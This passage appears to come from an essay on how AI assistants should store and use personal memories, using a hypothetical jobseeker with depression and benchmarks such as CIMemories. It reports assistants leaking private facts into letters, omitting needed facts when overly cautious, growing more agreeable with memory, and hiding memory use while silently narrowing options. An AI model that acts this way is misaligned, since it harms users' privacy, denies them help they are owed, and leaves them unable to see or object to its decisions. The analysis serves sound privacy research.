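| After the question about sick leave | The record contains her depression and the dates of her leave | The record is empty | The record contains her liking for short letters; she declines an offer to save more |
| When she asks for the cover letter | The draft explains the gap as "a period of ill health" | The assistant asks for her work history and preferred style | The assistant asks for her work history but already knows the style |
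| Main risk | She sends the letter without noticing | She gets tired of repeating herself | The assistant has missed a hint about her illness and saved it |

The advice on sick leave can be equally good in all three cases, because she has just told the assistant everything it needs. Memory matters only afterwards. With the first set of defaults, the draft might even get a higher rating than the others, because it handles the gap smoothly and saves her some typing.

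If Dana instead asks which jobs would suit her, remembering freely looks better. An assistant that knows about her depression could steer her away from night shifts, unlike one that keeps nothing. With the third set, the assistant could ask whether there is anything about her health or routine it should consider. Having to decide whether to repeat the diagnosis is a real burden, but if she did, she would be disclosing it to get help choosing a job.

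The third set depends on the assistant recognising what is sensitive. If it saved the dates of her leave as part of her work history, it could later write a draft that explains the gap as "medical leave", even if it had never stored the word "depression". Separating memories by topic wouldn't prevent this, but a rule against explaining gaps to an employer without asking her would.

### Instructions, principles and training

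Instructions are the quickest way to change how an assistant uses memory, because the developer only has to edit text. They worked well in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations but poorly in CIMemories, where more cautious prompts led GPT-5 to leave out necessary facts along with private ones. The tasks may explain the difference. Kaneko and colleagues' assistant could usually help without stating any personal attribute, whereas a letter to a bank has to include some personal facts and omit others.

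An instruction also leaves the private fact in the text that the model reads. Removing the fact before the model sees it is more reliable, because the model can't copy Dana's diagnosis from memory into the letter if the software never supplies it. But the software then has to decide correctly what to remove.

Written principles, such as those in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, can cover cases that no list of instructions anticipates. A developer could add the principle that users who share information for one purpose haven't agreed to every other use of it. A model that had learned the reason for this principle might apply it to cover letters, visa applications and birthday speeches without a rule for each. But a broad principle leaves room for interpretation, so developers still have to test how the model applies it.

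Preference training can teach more specific judgement if the ratings come from the users whose memories are being used. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a reward model on users' judgements of replies that drew on their own memories. The model predicted clear preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with about 58% for a language model asked to judge directly. The paper warns that a predicted preference isn't consent to collect or keep information. The reward model also scores one reply at a time, so it can't account for how the record grows.

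Another approach trains models directly on what to share and what to withhold. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that training on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while keeping replies useful. The choice of reward matters a great deal here. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a reward used in such training:

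reward = (share of necessary facts included) − (share of private facts revealed)

This reward would be unbalanced if a developer used it on CIMemories, where a message has on average about 7 facts to include and 84 to withhold. Leaving out one necessary fact would lower the reward by about 0.15, while revealing one private fact would lower it by about 0.01. Omitting Dana's last job would therefore be penalized as much as revealing a dozen of her secrets, though she is unlikely to consider them equally bad.

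*It Takes Two* proposes a different target. If A is the information that a task T requires and D is the information that doesn't belong in it, the model should satisfy

π(reply | A, D, T) = π(reply | A, T)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each possible reply. In other words, the cover letter should come out the same whether or not the model has seen the diagnosis. To approach this, the model first writes reasons for including or withholding each fact. Two copies of it then act as teachers, one with the reasons for including facts and the other with the reasons for withholding them, and the model learns to write replies that both consider likely. Small models trained this way did better than models trained on the single reward. But someone still has to decide which facts belong in D, and that is where the criterion comes in.

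### Testing what the assistant does

CIMemories is useful because it penalises both oversharing and excessive caution. It contains profiles of ten invented people, with about 147 facts each, and pairs them with tasks such as negotiating a lease or applying for a loan. Completeness is the share of necessary facts the model includes. A violation occurs if the model reveals a fact in even one task where it doesn't belong.

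This strict measure shows how small risks add up. If a model has a probability p of revealing a particular fact each time it writes a message, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of revealing a fact, five independent attempts have about a 23% chance of revealing it at least once. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld, and after 40 it had revealed 9.6%. The figure reached 25.1% when it wrote every message five times. It also left out necessary facts, with a completeness score of only 56.6%. The paper quotes a message to a landlord that mentioned the suspension of the user's nursing licence.

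Mireshghallah and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so these figures don't show how well current assistants behave. The test also has gaps. GPT-5 decided which facts belonged in which messages by imitating people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the test counted only the cases where all three agreed. Another model then looked for facts stated in full, so "a period of ill health" wouldn't count as revealing depression.

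CIMemories also covers single messages to other people, not months of advice to the user. A developer would need to add long simulated conversations, to see whether a new model draws out more information than the old one, and cases in which the best reply doesn't use memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for the overuse of memory in conversation, and found that memory also made replies more agreeable in tone. None of these tests measures endorsement. To measure it, developers would have to show volunteers their own records after several months and count which entries they delete, which they are glad of and which surprise them.

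### Is restraint good for people?

One objection is that disclosure helps people, so an assistant that discourages it may do harm. Ho and colleagues found benefits even for people who thought they were confiding in a chatbot. Many participants in Xu and colleagues' study had shared private details because they needed advice on relationships, health or the law.

But the defaults proposed here mostly restrict what happens after a disclosure. Dana can still talk about her depression for an hour, and may do so more freely if the assistant won't bring it up later. The objection is stronger against limits on follow-up questions, because a lonely person may never mention a serious symptom unless someone asks. A service that people join for health check-ins should therefore ask and remember more than a general-purpose assistant.

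Restraint can also seem paternalistic. If Dana is an adult who wants a well-informed assistant, it isn't obvious why a company should decide that her diagnosis is too delicate to save. Treating depression as something to hide could even reinforce the stigma. This is a good argument against banning such memories, but a weaker one against saving them only once she agrees. The company has to pick some default, and she can change this one with a single choice that covers all later conversations.

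The company could still choose a bad default, and it can't reliably detect this by counting the people who change the setting, because many people keep whatever they are given. It could instead ask a random sample of users to choose with nothing preselected. If most of them wanted the assistant to save health details, and still did after seeing their records, the restrictive default would fail the criterion.

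The hardest objection is that an assistant hides what it knows when it uses memory without mentioning it. If an everyday assistant concealed its memory, as the one in the DeepMind trial did, it might seem perceptive when it was consulting a file. If it quietly left demanding jobs off Dana's list because of her depression, she wouldn't know about the decision and so couldn't object to it.

An assistant should therefore never deny having a memory, and should explain what it used when asked. It can apply a preference for short letters without saying so, since the result is easy to see and does no harm. But it should tell the user when a memory changes which options it offers. Telling the user partly conflicts with the aim of mentioning memories less, because a mention can prompt further disclosure. A label beside the reply, which Dana could open to see the memories behind it, might inform her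 without inviting an answer. But people may not open it, and nobody seems to have tested whether such labels prompt disclosure the way mentions in the conversation can.
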